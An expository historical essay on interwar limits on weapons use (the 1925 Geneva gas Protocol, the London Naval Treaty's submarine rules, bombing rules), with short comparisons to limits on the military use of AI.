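# What interwar limits on the use of weapons teach about limits on the use of AI

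## What is the difference between limiting how many weapons exist and limiting how they are used?

Arms control means agreements by which states restrict the weapons they build, own or use. Governments attempted many such agreements between the world wars, from 1918 to 1939. They capped their fleets, banned the use of poison gas, wrote rules for submarines that attacked merchant ships, and argued for most of two decades about bombers. Some agreements restricted the weapons themselves, while others restricted only how commanders could use them. The limits on use had a mixed record. The gas ban mostly held between powers that could retaliate with gas, but the submarine rules and the appeals to spare cities collapsed once war came.

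Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology has many civilian uses, but that states could still prohibit or regulate particular uses of it. Judging how such rules might fare requires looking at earlier limits on use. Those from the interwar period are unusually instructive because largely the same governments backed the rules that held and the rules that failed.

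### Numbers, type and use

A limit on numbers restricts how much of something a state may have. A limit on type restricts what a weapon may be like. A limit on use restricts what a state may do with a weapon it may lawfully own.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number, type and use of weapons. It limited numbers by allowing the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. It limited type by holding submarines to a displacement of 2,000 tons, apart from three larger boats for each power. It limited use through Article 22, which required submarines to obey the same law as surface warships in their dealings with merchant ships. A navy could comply fully with the first two limits and still break Article 22 within hours, using a submarine the treaty allowed.

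The main difference is that a limit on the number or type of weapons takes some away in peacetime, while a limit on use does not. When numbers or types are limited, a rival can try to count or measure what remains. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbade gas and germ warfare, belonged to the laws of war. As Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it did not in itself stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons, so a state could fill its warehouses with mustard gas without breaching it.

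At the disarmament conference that the League of Nations (the international organisation founded after the First World War) held in Geneva in 1932, the Soviet delegation called prohibitions on use "inadequate and of merely secondary importance" and wanted a ban on peacetime preparations instead. This is a serious objection, since a use rule requires restraint when a state has the weapon ready and the strongest reasons to fire it. But the committee report that records the objection, *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), also contains a good reply. The committee found that a chemical becomes a weapon only through the use someone makes of it, and that most of the equipment for spreading it had other uses too. A ban on possession would have interfered with the ordinary chemical industry. The committee did condemn devices that served no purpose except chemical warfare, but for the substances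 themselves it could only draw the line at use.

The phrase "qualitative disarmament", common in documents from the 1930s, can mislead because its definition included use, but delegates mostly meant types of weapon. The conference defined it as choosing classes of weapon "the possession or use of which should be absolutely prohibited", in a resolution that the British minister Anthony Eden proposed and later reported to Parliament (Hansard, 1932). In practice, the delegates looked for the weapons that were most offensive in character, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. An American motion, reported in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion's *Prohibited Arms* (1932), called for the abolition of tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas. The lessons for AI come mainly from limits on use, which the delegates largely passed over except for chemicals.

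Limits on use can be total or conditional. A total ban permits no use at all, and "no gas" is the standard example. A conditional rule allows an act in some circumstances and forbids it in others. The 1932 committee had to choose between the two when one delegation observed that tear gas, taken alone, did not especially threaten civilians. The committee accepted tear gas for police work but refused to exempt it in war. It reasoned that armies would have trouble establishing which gas an enemy had used and might in good faith accuse an enemy who had kept to the rule. For incendiary weapons, the same committee chose a conditional rule. It exempted projectiles made for shooting at aircraft, provided that armies used them only for that purpose, but it did not explain how an enemy could check this.

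### What the First World War had shown

States had tried limits on use before 1914. At The Hague in 1899, a group of governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry 170 tons of gas towards the French and British lines. Britain and France protested. Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles, and a cylinder is not a projectile. Scharre and Lamberth consider this technically correct, though they add that Germany had already fired gas-filled projectiles twice, in October 1914 and January 1915, with no effect. A few months after Ypres, the British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos, and before long both sides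 were firing gas shells and no longer pretended to respect the declaration. The declaration had banned only one means of delivering gas, which left every other means open. The drafters of the Geneva Protocol avoided this mistake by banning gases together with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices".

The rules at sea failed for a different reason. Custom had long required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and put its crew and passengers in safety, before sinking it. German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and in 1922 five governments recorded in a treaty the "practical impossibility of using submarines as commerce destroyers" without breaking such rules. Fewer rules covered war in the air. A Hague declaration of 1899 banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but according to *Proposed Rules for the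 Regulation of Aerial Warfare* it bound only the states that had ratified it. The 1907 conference also banned the bombardment of undefended towns by any means. A month into the war, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to make 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people. This was far fewer than the 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war, but the raids left a fear of bombing that shaped British policy for the next twenty years.

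### The interwar instruments

Diplomats produced seven main texts on gas, submarines and bombing between 1922 and 1938.

| Instrument | Date | What it forbade | Whom it bound | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington treaty on submarines and gas | 6 February 1922 | Using submarines as commerce destroyers; using poison gas | Nobody (the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed) | No: France did not ratify |
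| Hague air rules | Drafted December 1922 to February 1923 | Bombing anything except military objectives; bombing to terrorise civilians | Nobody (a commission drafted them for six countries) | No |
| Geneva Protocol | 17 June 1925 | Using gas or bacteriological weapons in war | States that ratified (the United States and Japan signed in 1925 but ratified only in the 1970s) | Yes, from 8 February 1928 |
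| Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty | 22 April 1930 | Sinking a merchant ship before its crew and passengers are safe, unless it persistently refuses to stop or resists search | The United States, Japan and the British Commonwealth | Yes, from 31 December 1930 |
| Submarine protocol | 6 November 1936 | The same acts as Article 22 | More than forty states by 1939, including France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union | Yes, at once |
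| Nyon arrangement | 14 September 1937 | Submarine attacks in the Mediterranean, in breach of the 1930 rules, on merchant ships not belonging to either side in the Spanish Civil War | Bulgaria, Egypt, France, Greece, Romania, the Soviet Union, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia | Yes, at once |
| League resolution on bombing | September 1938 | Intentional bombing of civilians; attacks on anything but identifiable military objectives; negligent bombing of civilians nearby | Nobody: it stated principles | Not a treaty |

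Only four of the seven ever had legal force, and later accounts sometimes obscure this. *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (Ford, 2021) lists the Washington agreement against submarines as commerce destroyers among the restrictions that "clearly did not hold" in the Second World War. But that treaty never took effect because the French government did not ratify it, according to a note in the U.S. Department of State's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922). Article I would have allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship once everyone aboard was safe. Article III would have made any officer who broke that rule liable to trial as if for piracy, even if he had acted under orders. Article IV would have banned the use of submarines against commerce altogether. In 1930 the powers dropped the total ban and kept the conditional rule.

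Twice, a limit on use failed to bind important powers because negotiators had combined it with something more contentious. France objected to the submarine provisions of the treaty that banned gas, so the gas ban failed too, and negotiators had to try again with a separate ban in 1925. According to a 1937 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, France and Italy could not accept the London treaty as a whole, so its submarine rules, in Article 22, did not formally bind them until diplomats moved those rules to a separate protocol in 1936.

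The London treaty's ship limits expired at the end of 1936, but its submarine rules, in Article 22, had no time limit under Article 23 (copy at the National Library of New Zealand). The official record is slightly muddled. Some accounts date the treaty from 27 October 1930, when most of the signatories ratified it, while the UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) gives 31 December, when the Irish Free State did. It also lists France and Italy as ratifying on 6 November 1936. This appears to confuse the treaty with the new protocol, the *Procès-Verbal*, which they signed that day and which opens by stating that not all the signatories had ratified the 1930 treaty.

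The texts on bombing were the weakest. When a member of the British Parliament asked in 1930 what had happened to the 1923 air rules, the minister replied that the powers had not been able to agree on them and that nobody had taken steps to ratify them (Hansard (1930)). The League's Assembly passed the 1938 resolution without dissent, though Poland and Hungary abstained on part of the package. The resolution presented its three principles as "a necessary basis for any subsequent regulations", so the regulations did not yet exist. In March 1939, six months before war began, another member asked when the resolution would become operative, and the government answered that the whole question was under consideration (Hansard (1939)).

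### Keeping to a limit and breaking it

Compliance means keeping to a rule, whatever the motive. A state may comply out of principle or fear, or because it lacks the means to break the rule. The list of parties in the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* includes Afghanistan, Nepal and Switzerland, none of which has a coast. These states complied fully with the submarine rules, but their compliance is not evidence that the rules restrained anyone.

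Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a rule. It need not involve inspectors, and Scharre and Lamberth count ordinary intelligence work. They also note that the openness that reassures a rival may show him where one's forces are weak. For limits on use, verification often means working out afterwards what happened and who did it. In 1938 the League's Assembly praised Britain for setting up a committee to examine bombings of civilians in Spain, and took note of China's request for a similar one (the text is at the National Library of New Zealand). The Nyon arrangement handled the same problem more cleverly, because its parties agreed to keep their own submarines out of the Mediterranean unless they were in fixed exercise areas, or travelling on the surface with an escort and after notice to the others (lagen.nu, *Nyon Agreement, 1937*, 1937). A patrol that met a submerged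 submarine outside those areas could be fairly sure that it did not belong to a party keeping the agreement.

Breakout is abandoning a limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. Breakout time is how long a state needs, after deciding to abandon the limit, to get a militarily useful result. For a limit on cruisers, that is the years it takes to build one. For a limit on use, it may be very short, because a state that already has gas shells only needs to issue them and give the order. Leaving an agreement is not always breakout. A party could withdraw from the Nyon Agreement on thirty days' notice, and any other party could then leave on the same date, so nobody stood to gain much by surprise.

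A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act committed in response to an enemy's unlawful act. The British gas attack at Loos is the obvious example, though if Germany was right that releasing gas from cylinders was lawful, Britain had nothing to excuse. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war and international condemnation does not. If so, a rule limiting use gives little protection to a state that cannot retaliate.

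Many states ratified the Geneva Protocol with reservations, which are conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. These states said the ban would lapse if an enemy used gas against them, and some added that they owed restraint only to other parties. In effect, they promised only not to use gas first. The 1899 declaration had similar limits for all its parties. It applied only in wars between them, and it stopped binding them as soon as an outsider entered the war on either side.

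### The same distinction in AI

A cap on the computing power a state may have limits numbers, as the cruiser quotas did. A ban on models with a particular dangerous ability would limit type. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon limits use, and is a total use ban. A rule that an AI system may fire a weapon only after a person has approved the shot is a conditional use rule, and this approval is called human authorisation. Limits on the use of AI restrict a system's deployment mode, meaning its task, its authority to act, its connections and the human approval it needs, but let its owner keep the system. The League committee's 1932 finding about chemicals applies fairly well to AI. The same model might summarise weather reports in one office and select targets in another, and an outsider who examined only the model could not tell which it was being used for.

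## Why did the ban on poison gas hold between the great powers but not in Ethiopia or China?

### What the parties promised

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is barely a page long, and very little of it creates an obligation. The preamble, in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), condemns "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". In the key sentence, the parties "accept this prohibition", extend it to bacteriological warfare and "agree to be bound as between themselves". The rest covers signatures, ratifications and new members. The Protocol does not provide for inspections, investigations of alleged attacks or penalties.

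The delegates did consider limiting possession. Zanders traces an American proposal to ban gas exports through the committees at Geneva. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no way to arm themselves, while countries with one could go on making gas. Customs officers would also have had to tell war chemicals from commercial ones, a problem the 1932 committee later faced. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that a ban on the trade mattered far less than a promise by every state not to wage gas warfare. The delegates wrote down that promise and left manufacture to a later disarmament conference, which collapsed in the 1930s without an agreement.

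The Protocol bound its parties "as between themselves", which made it a contract. According to Zanders, this meant in practice that a state attacked with gas could answer with gas, and that nobody owed restraint to an outsider, a colony or a rebel movement. Reservations like the one Britain made in 1930 put the same limits in writing. Britain would "cease to be bound" towards any enemy that used gas or whose allies did (Hansard, 1955).

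The same page of Hansard lists the countries that had made the promise. France ratified in 1926, Italy and the Soviet Union in April 1928, and Germany and China in 1929. Ethiopia joined on 18 September 1935, two weeks before Italy invaded, though another list gives 7 October, four days after the invasion. With either date, both countries were parties when Italy began its gas attacks in December.

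The United States had championed the ban but did not join it. General Amos Fries, who ran the American army's Chemical Warfare Service for most of the 1920s, thought disarmament was a communist plot. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* recounts how his service and its friends in Congress, the American Chemical Society and the veterans' groups persuaded the Senate not to ratify the Protocol. Japan had signed it but did not ratify it either. The Protocol therefore gave China no protection against Japan, and the United States and Japan had no obligations to each other under it.

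The treaty alone does not explain where the ban held. Italy used gas in Ethiopia despite the treaty, while the United States and Japan, which were not bound by it, did not use gas against each other.

### Restraint in Europe

When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all pledged to keep to the Protocol, but none trusted the others to do so. The British government had handed out more than 30 million respirators and had the BBC ready to broadcast gas warnings, according to *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017). Britain was at first less prepared to attack with gas. When the war started, it had about 500 tons of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs, according to *Churchill and Mustard Gas* (Tucker-Jones). By Schmidt's figures, it made 40,719 tons of mustard gas during the war, along with 14,042 tons of phosgene (which attacks the lungs) and tear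 gases.

The Protocol came closest to failing in Europe in the summer of 1940, when France had fallen and the British expected a German landing. General Dill, the head of the army, wanted to use gas on the invaders without waiting for Germany to use it first, and Winston Churchill, the prime minister, agreed. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay date July 6 1944* quotes his minute of 30 June 1940, which asked for monthly output figures and called for faster production. If the Germans got ashore, he wrote, there could be "no better points for application of mustard than these beaches". He saw "no need to wait for the enemy to adopt such methods", because the enemy would adopt them anyway if they gave it an advantage.

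The plan called for Britain to use gas first against another party to the Protocol, which it had promised not to do, and to start a gas war with only a small stock of gas. No landing came, so nobody knows whether Churchill would have given the order, but the plan is hard to reconcile with the view that law or moral revulsion was enough to restrain Britain.

Germany, meanwhile, had tabun, the first nerve agent, which was much worse than mustard gas and could kill within minutes by stopping the muscles from working properly. A chemist at IG Farben had found it in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and a plant in Silesia made roughly 12,000 tons of it during the war. The Allies had no equivalent, and Schmidt notes that their intelligence agencies knew almost nothing about tabun until Germany surrendered. Germany could therefore have used it against troops who had no idea what it was.

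One account of why Germany did not use its nerve agents against the Allies comes from Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director. He recalled telling Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, since much of the underlying chemistry had already been published. If his account is true, Germany was partly deterred by a weapon its enemies did not have. But Ambros was not a disinterested witness (a court at Nuremberg convicted him over slave labour), and his story is weak evidence. Others have pointed to Hitler's own experience of being gassed in 1918, which is well attested. However, his government murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in the death camps, so a personal horror of gas seems a poor explanation.

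German restraint had at least one serious exception. In 1942, German troops in Crimea reportedly forced gas or toxic smoke into quarries where Soviet soldiers and civilians were sheltering, and killed almost 3,000 of them. The victims were trapped underground and could not retaliate.

### Two scares

On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari, in southern Italy, and destroyed an American cargo ship, the *John Harvey*. The ship was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard bombs, which the Allies wanted nearby in case Germany began using gas. Mustard spread through the oily water and drifted over the town. Hospitals took in more than 600 gassed servicemen, of whom 83 had died by the end of the month. Nobody properly counted the civilian casualties. Doctors who did not know about the cargo left men lying in contaminated clothes.

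Stewart Alexander, an American medical officer, traced the mustard gas to the Allied ship by working out where the victims had been during the raid. The Germans had been the obvious suspects. Commanders kept the matter secret, and Churchill had the injuries entered in British records as burns from enemy action. In February 1944 the American chiefs of staff admitted the accident and repeated that they would use gas only in retaliation.

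*United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* describes the common view that American policy was to retaliate automatically for any Axis use of gas. Such a policy would have been dangerous at Bari, where the Allies would have started a gas war over their own bombs if they had retaliated on their first impression. They avoided escalation because a doctor had time to find out what had happened, and because they preferred embarrassment to a wider war.

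The other scare came on 6 July 1944, when Churchill, with German flying bombs falling on London, asked his Chiefs of Staff to study the use of gas against Germany. He was prepared to use it if Britain's survival was at stake, or if it would bring victory a year sooner. He wanted the study done "in cold blood by sensible people", not by the "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists" he expected to object. He thought it absurd to worry about morality when every side had used gas in the previous war, and compared changing attitudes to bombing cities with changes in women's skirt lengths.

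According to Schmidt, the Chiefs of Staff replied by describing a "massive hammer blow" by all the British and American long-range bombers, combining high explosive with gas. Phosgene could hit 1,000 tactical targets or 20 German cities, and mustard could hit 1,500 tactical targets or 60 cities. They advised against the attack because Germany would retaliate at once, with London as the main target. They also warned that the British public, after five years of war, might resent being gassed if its own government could have avoided it, and that German guards might put Allied prisoners to work in contaminated areas. In France, gas might help to break the German line, but it could then slow the Allied advance and turn local people against the armies liberating them.

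The Allies could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could drop on Britain. But General Ismay, Churchill's military adviser, argued that the German authorities could control a cowed population under gas attack much as they already did under ordinary bombing, and he did not think the same was true of the British. A democracy might therefore have more to fear from a gas exchange than its enemy did, even if it was winning. Churchill reluctantly accepted the advice against using gas for the time being.

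Schmidt wonders whether the Chiefs overstated how ready they were for a gas attack, so as to satisfy Churchill while talking him out of one. He makes clear that this is speculation, but he has reason to doubt their figures, because later calculations suggested that an attack on this scale needed far more munitions than planners had assumed.

### Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. By December an Ethiopian counter-offensive was pushing back part of the Italian army in the north, and Italian aircraft began to drop mustard gas. Mussolini's telegrams show that in October he had authorised General Graziani to use gas as a last resort, and that on 28 December he allowed Marshal Badoglio, the commander in the north, to use any gas on a vast scale. The Italians used an estimated 300 to 500 tons of mustard gas, as well as some phosgene and arsenic-based irritants.

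Italy dropped most of its mustard gas in bombs and sprayed the rest from aircraft. Haile Selassie, the Ethiopian emperor, told the League's Assembly in June 1936 that aircraft had dropped a "fine, death-dealing rain" over soldiers, villages, cattle and water. He said the Italians had turned to this when they feared a rout. Most of his soldiers had no masks and many were barefoot, so they had no protection from a liquid that burns skin and stays on the ground. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with and almost no aircraft.

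In March 1936, Marcel Junod, a Swiss doctor representing the International Committee of the Red Cross, found large numbers of men burned by gas near the Ethiopian town of Korem. British doctors with Red Cross ambulances treated others. When a League committee asked for evidence that April, the Red Cross, which had some of the best witnesses, refused to provide any, saying it had to stay neutral.

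Italy denied using gas but also argued that any use would have been a lawful reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, such as killing prisoners and firing expanding bullets. The reprisal argument was weak because Ethiopia had not used gas and Italy had ratified the Protocol without reservation. The Italian defence ministry did not admit the use of gas until 1996.

The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for the invasion itself, but they did not cover oil. It added nothing substantial in response to the use of gas. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936, and the League dropped the sanctions in July. That same month, Schmidt records, British planners were discussing gas "as a retaliatory measure in war", and the Committee of Imperial Defence ordered a pilot plant to make up to 50 tons of a new agent a week, on top of the 20 tons of mustard that existing facilities could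 produce. Britain was preparing to retaliate if it was attacked with gas, though it would not punish Italy for gassing Ethiopians.

World opinion had a small effect on Mussolini. Early in January 1936 he told Badoglio to suspend gas attacks until the League's upcoming meetings were over, unless they were militarily necessary. The suspension lasted only weeks.

### China

Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1992) describes how Japan began secretly making poison gas on the island of Okunoshima in 1929. Japanese troops used it in China soon after full-scale war broke out in July 1937. Some commanders were reluctant to use it at first because they considered gas demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. According to Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, this reluctance lasted until about spring 1938, when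 Chinese resistance grew so fierce that gas became routine.

The best contemporary evidence is an American intelligence file dated 15 November 1941, which Wakabayashi reproduces. China had by then alleged 876 gas attacks. Brigadier General Sherman Miles, who compiled the file, thought there was no way to check that figure. For example, his papers record that in the autumn of 1937 two doctors from American and British gunboats went to a hospital in Nanking to see three or four supposed mustard gas casualties. Ten days had passed since the alleged attack, and the British doctor said the condition "might have been scabies", but the Austrian head of the hospital certified that it was mustard gas.

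Other cases left less doubt. In July 1938 a British doctor examined 19 Chinese soldiers from the fighting at Matang, on the Yangtze, and expected five of them to die. Four more suspected gas victims had died before he arrived. The American embassy thought his diagnosis could be accepted without question. In October 1941, Chinese troops at Ichang had broken through a ring of Japanese strong points when the Japanese fired gas shells at them. The American Chemical Warfare Service concluded from the reports that the gas was lewisite, which blisters like mustard but acts much faster. The Japanese historians Awaya Kentaro and Yoshimi Yoshiaki later studied the Japanese army's records and concluded that only gas had saved it from a disastrous defeat there.

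In May 1939, Japan's Imperial Headquarters ordered field units to use "special material yellow", a code name for mustard gas or lewisite, and to study its value in operations. The code name suggests that the army wanted to hide its use of gas. Secrecy may have spared Japan some bad publicity, but foreign governments soon found out. China had already filed evidence with the League in 1938, and copies of Miles's file went to President Roosevelt and most of the senior American command.

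Other governments knew Japan was using gas but were indifferent. But in 1942 the Chinese foreign minister asked Washington to threaten retaliation after gas attacks in eastern Chekiang, as Under Secretary of State Welles recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Churchill had recently made a similar threat to Germany on behalf of the Soviet Union. Roosevelt (1942) made the threat in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, promising that if Japan kept using gas against China, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and respond with "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

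A month later, China's ambassador in London gave the Pacific War Council a detailed written complaint, but the United States, Britain and the other Allied governments ignored it. In June 1943 Roosevelt issued a broader warning that covered any use of gas by any Axis power. Papers Past's *Gas Warfare* reported it as a promise of "full and swift retaliation". The Americans never carried out either threat. After the war, Thomas Morrow, an American prosecutor at the Tokyo trials, presented a report on Japanese gas warfare in China from 1937 to 1945. If his dates are right, the attacks continued after both warnings. The Americans sent him home without explanation, and the court heard no more of the charge.

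### What explains the difference?

Four explanations are common: states feared retaliation in kind, gas was of little use in battle, armies were not ready to use it, or gas carried a moral stigma. All four can be made to fit Europe, but they fit less well when the colonial and Asian wars are included.

| War | Did the Protocol bind both sides? | Could the side at risk answer with gas? | Was gas used? |
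| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes, heavily |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | No | Barely | Yes, repeatedly |
| Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Yes | Yes | Reportedly, against people trapped underground |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | No | The United States could; Japan less and less | Not as a matter of policy |

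The ability to retaliate matches the outcomes much better than the treaty does. But these countries differed in many other ways, and we can't rule out those differences as the cause by comparing the five wars in the table. Comparing how the same government treated different enemies gives better evidence.

Japan provides the clearest comparison. In July 1940 its high command authorised gas in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff expressly prohibited it. The history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) presumes that the high command did not want to use gas near Western powers that could reply in kind. That motive is an inference. The army may instead have seen little need for gas, because the French authorities had agreed to let the Japanese in. Still, the same army could forbid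 gas in Indochina while using it freely in China, including at Ichang, and moral objections to gas can hardly explain the difference.

Italy also used gas against one enemy but not another. Graziani, who had used it on the southern front in Ethiopia, commanded the Italian army in Libya in 1940. A much smaller British force routed that army over the following winter, but Italy did not use gas. Spain had gassed Moroccan rebels in the 1920s, but Schmidt notes that no reports of gas in its civil war a decade later were ever confirmed, apart from one alleged use of tear gas.

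These comparisons count heavily against the view that armies held back only because they were not ready to use gas. Schmidt quotes the historian Edward Spiers, who considered "lack of preparedness" a principal reason the major powers did not use gas. Schmidt disagrees, and he seems to have the stronger argument. Britain was least prepared in 1940, when Churchill was keenest to use gas first. By 1944 it had tens of thousands of tons of gas and decided against using it first. Lack of preparation may also be partly an effect of restraint, since an army that does not expect to use gas will not spend much on it.

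Low battlefield value is a harder explanation to dismiss. Gas depends on the weather, hampers the side using it, and does less harm to soldiers with masks and protective clothing. The British Chiefs of Staff worried about this in France. But gas worked well enough at Ichang and in Ethiopia because the men exposed to it had little or no protection, so its value depended on how well the enemy was protected. The countries that could protect their soldiers from gas were mostly the ones that could also make it, which makes it hard to separate this explanation from fear of retaliation. Graziani's restraint in Libya fits both explanations equally well, because the British had gas masks and mustard gas.

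The documents from 1944 suggest that fear of retaliation mattered more than doubts about the weapon, at least in Britain's decision not to use gas that year. The Chiefs of Staff thought gas could cause enormous casualties in German cities, but they feared the effect of German retaliation on London, on prisoners and on public morale. Ismay's argument was entirely about what would happen at home after Germany replied.

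But fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the great powers held back from using gas on each other, because it did not stop them from bombing each other's cities. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy on gas, makes this point. Both sides could expect any air raid to be answered with another and bombed anyway, so something else must have set gas apart.

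Moral stigma is most useful as an explanation here. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither cruelty nor uselessness explains why people treat gas as special. High explosives and flamethrowers are cruel too. Zanders quotes a League commission of military officers that made a similar point in 1920, calling gas cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods commonly employed". Price traced the difference to politics and accident. Diplomats had condemned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had made much use of them, so gas was already forbidden when the First World War began. After the war, the chemical lobby exaggerated the power of gas to protect its own budgets, and frightened the public into wanting gas banned. Schmidt's examples of the exaggeration include a prediction that one large bomb on Piccadilly Circus would kill everybody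 in central London.

Price argued that the taboo was tied to ideas of how "civilised" nations behaved towards each other, and that Europeans had long been willing to do things in colonial wars that they condemned at home. Such a prejudice would explain why Italy gassed Ethiopians and not the British, and why other governments did so little about it. But the peoples whom Europeans called uncivilised were generally also the ones who could not retaliate, so prejudice and fear of retaliation would lead us to expect nearly the same victims.

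There is good evidence that governments felt the stigma. Italy lied about its use of gas for sixty years, and Japan hid its own behind a code name. When Roosevelt issued his warning in 1943, Berlin radio indignantly denied any intention of using gas and spoke of "weapons which are barred by international agreements", according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943). But this shows only that breaking the rule was embarrassing. Italy and Japan used gas anyway, and Churchill was ready to use it in 1940.

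So stigma seems to have worked mainly by making leaders decide on gas separately, instead of treating it as one more kind of bomb. In 1944 Churchill had to ask for a special study, expected his own officers to object, and noted that he would have to "square" Stalin and Roosevelt. When leaders faced that decision, fear of retaliation gave them a strong reason not to start a gas war. Scharre and Lamberth also point to the rule's simplicity, since each side can see the other cross a line like "no gas". The strategist Thomas Schelling called such a line a focal point.

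The war between the United States and Japan could have shown whether stigma was enough to prevent the use of gas when there was little fear of retaliation. Neither country had ratified the Protocol, but in February 1944 Japan offered almost the same bargain through the Vatican's representative in Washington. The State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* (1944) records Japan's promise not to use gas if the United States did not. British intelligence warned, in an assessment reproduced by History Commons, that isolated Japanese commanders might use gas on their own initiative in an emergency. But by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American cities. Gas would also have been valuable to the Americans, who were losing thousands of men to Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels. British scientists had concluded in 1944 that mustard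 gas had great potential on the Pacific islands.

The Americans still did not use gas, which is some evidence for the stigma, but they also had practical reasons for restraint that weaken this evidence. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific might have brought a German one on Britain. After that, planners for the invasion of Japan found that they needed far more gas than they had. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted in Hoosier Scientist's *Whys and Hows of Chemical Warfare in WWII*, also judged that the toll of the fighting "was eroding American repugnance to gas", and that thousands of deaths in an invasion might have led the public to demand its use. Japan surrendered in August, before the invasion began.

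## Why did the submarine rules collapse so soon after war began?

Germany abandoned the submarine rules in October 1939, about six weeks into its war with Britain. The United States and Japan had both signed the rules, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to ignore them. Yet it never used gas against Japan, even though it had not ratified the gas ban. The submarine rules collapsed partly because they allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship only after a slow procedure that could easily get the submarine sunk.

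### What the rules required

Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which the 1936 protocol repeated word for word, required a submarine to put everyone aboard a merchant ship "in a place of safety" before sinking it, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The treaty (lagen.nu, *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments, 1930*, 1930) counted lifeboats as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was close by, so a submarine could not leave a crew in open boats in the middle of the Atlantic with no other ship nearby.

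Neither text defined a merchant ship. Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* traces the gap to the Washington conference of 1921–22, where the head of the Italian delegation asked for a definition. The American delegate Elihu Root replied that no term in international law had been better understood, and that defining it would only "weaken and confuse it". In 1930 the lawyers who drafted Article 22 added in their report that the term did not cover a ship taking part in hostilities in such a way as to lose its immunity, but they did not say what counted as taking part. Carrying a gun, sailing in a convoy or reporting a submarine's position by radio might each count, and British merchant ships did all three in the next war.

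### A lawful stop, step by step

The procedure came from centuries of surface warfare. A warship first ordered a merchant ship to stop. The warship could approach under a false flag but had to raise its own before firing, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*. If the merchant ship fled, the warship could fire to make it stop. Once the ship stopped, a boarding party examined its papers, which showed its owner, cargo and destination. A neutral ship with a harmless cargo went free. An enemy ship was a lawful prize, which the captor normally took into port. If that was impossible, the captor could sink it once everyone aboard was safe.

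Surface ships could stop and search merchant ships fairly easily near home. At the start of October 1939, the German navy recorded that its destroyers and torpedo boats had stopped and searched 104 steamers in the straits between Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and brought in 13. The figures come from the Office of Naval Intelligence's *War Diary, German Naval Staff, Operations Division, Part A, Volume 2* (1948), an American translation of the German naval staff's daily record.

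Every step was more dangerous for a submarine. It had to surface to send men across, giving up the concealment that was its main protection, and one shell through its hull could stop it from diving again. A merchant ship with a single gun could win the fight, and an unarmed ship could try to ram. The commander of the submarine U-3 reported that a Danish steamer and a Swedish one had both tried to ram him. According to reports from Denmark, he had torpedoed the Danish ship without warning, and outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right.

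Even a ship about to stop could radio for help first. On 5 September 1939 the British steamer *Bosnia* sent a distress call, and a submarine sank the ship after its crew had been rescued. Such a call showed British aircraft and destroyers where to look while the submarine was still on the surface.

The submarine's captain then had to find a safe place for the crew. The German prize rules, which governed the capture of ships, did not count lifeboats as safe in rough seas or far from the coast, according to an American naval attaché's report summarised in Warshipsresearch's *German submarines and the German prize rules* (2026). But a submarine had very little room for extra people. In early October U-35 sank a Greek steamer and landed her crew at Ventry Harbour in neutral Ireland. The naval staff remarked that any submarine calling at an Irish port risked internment.

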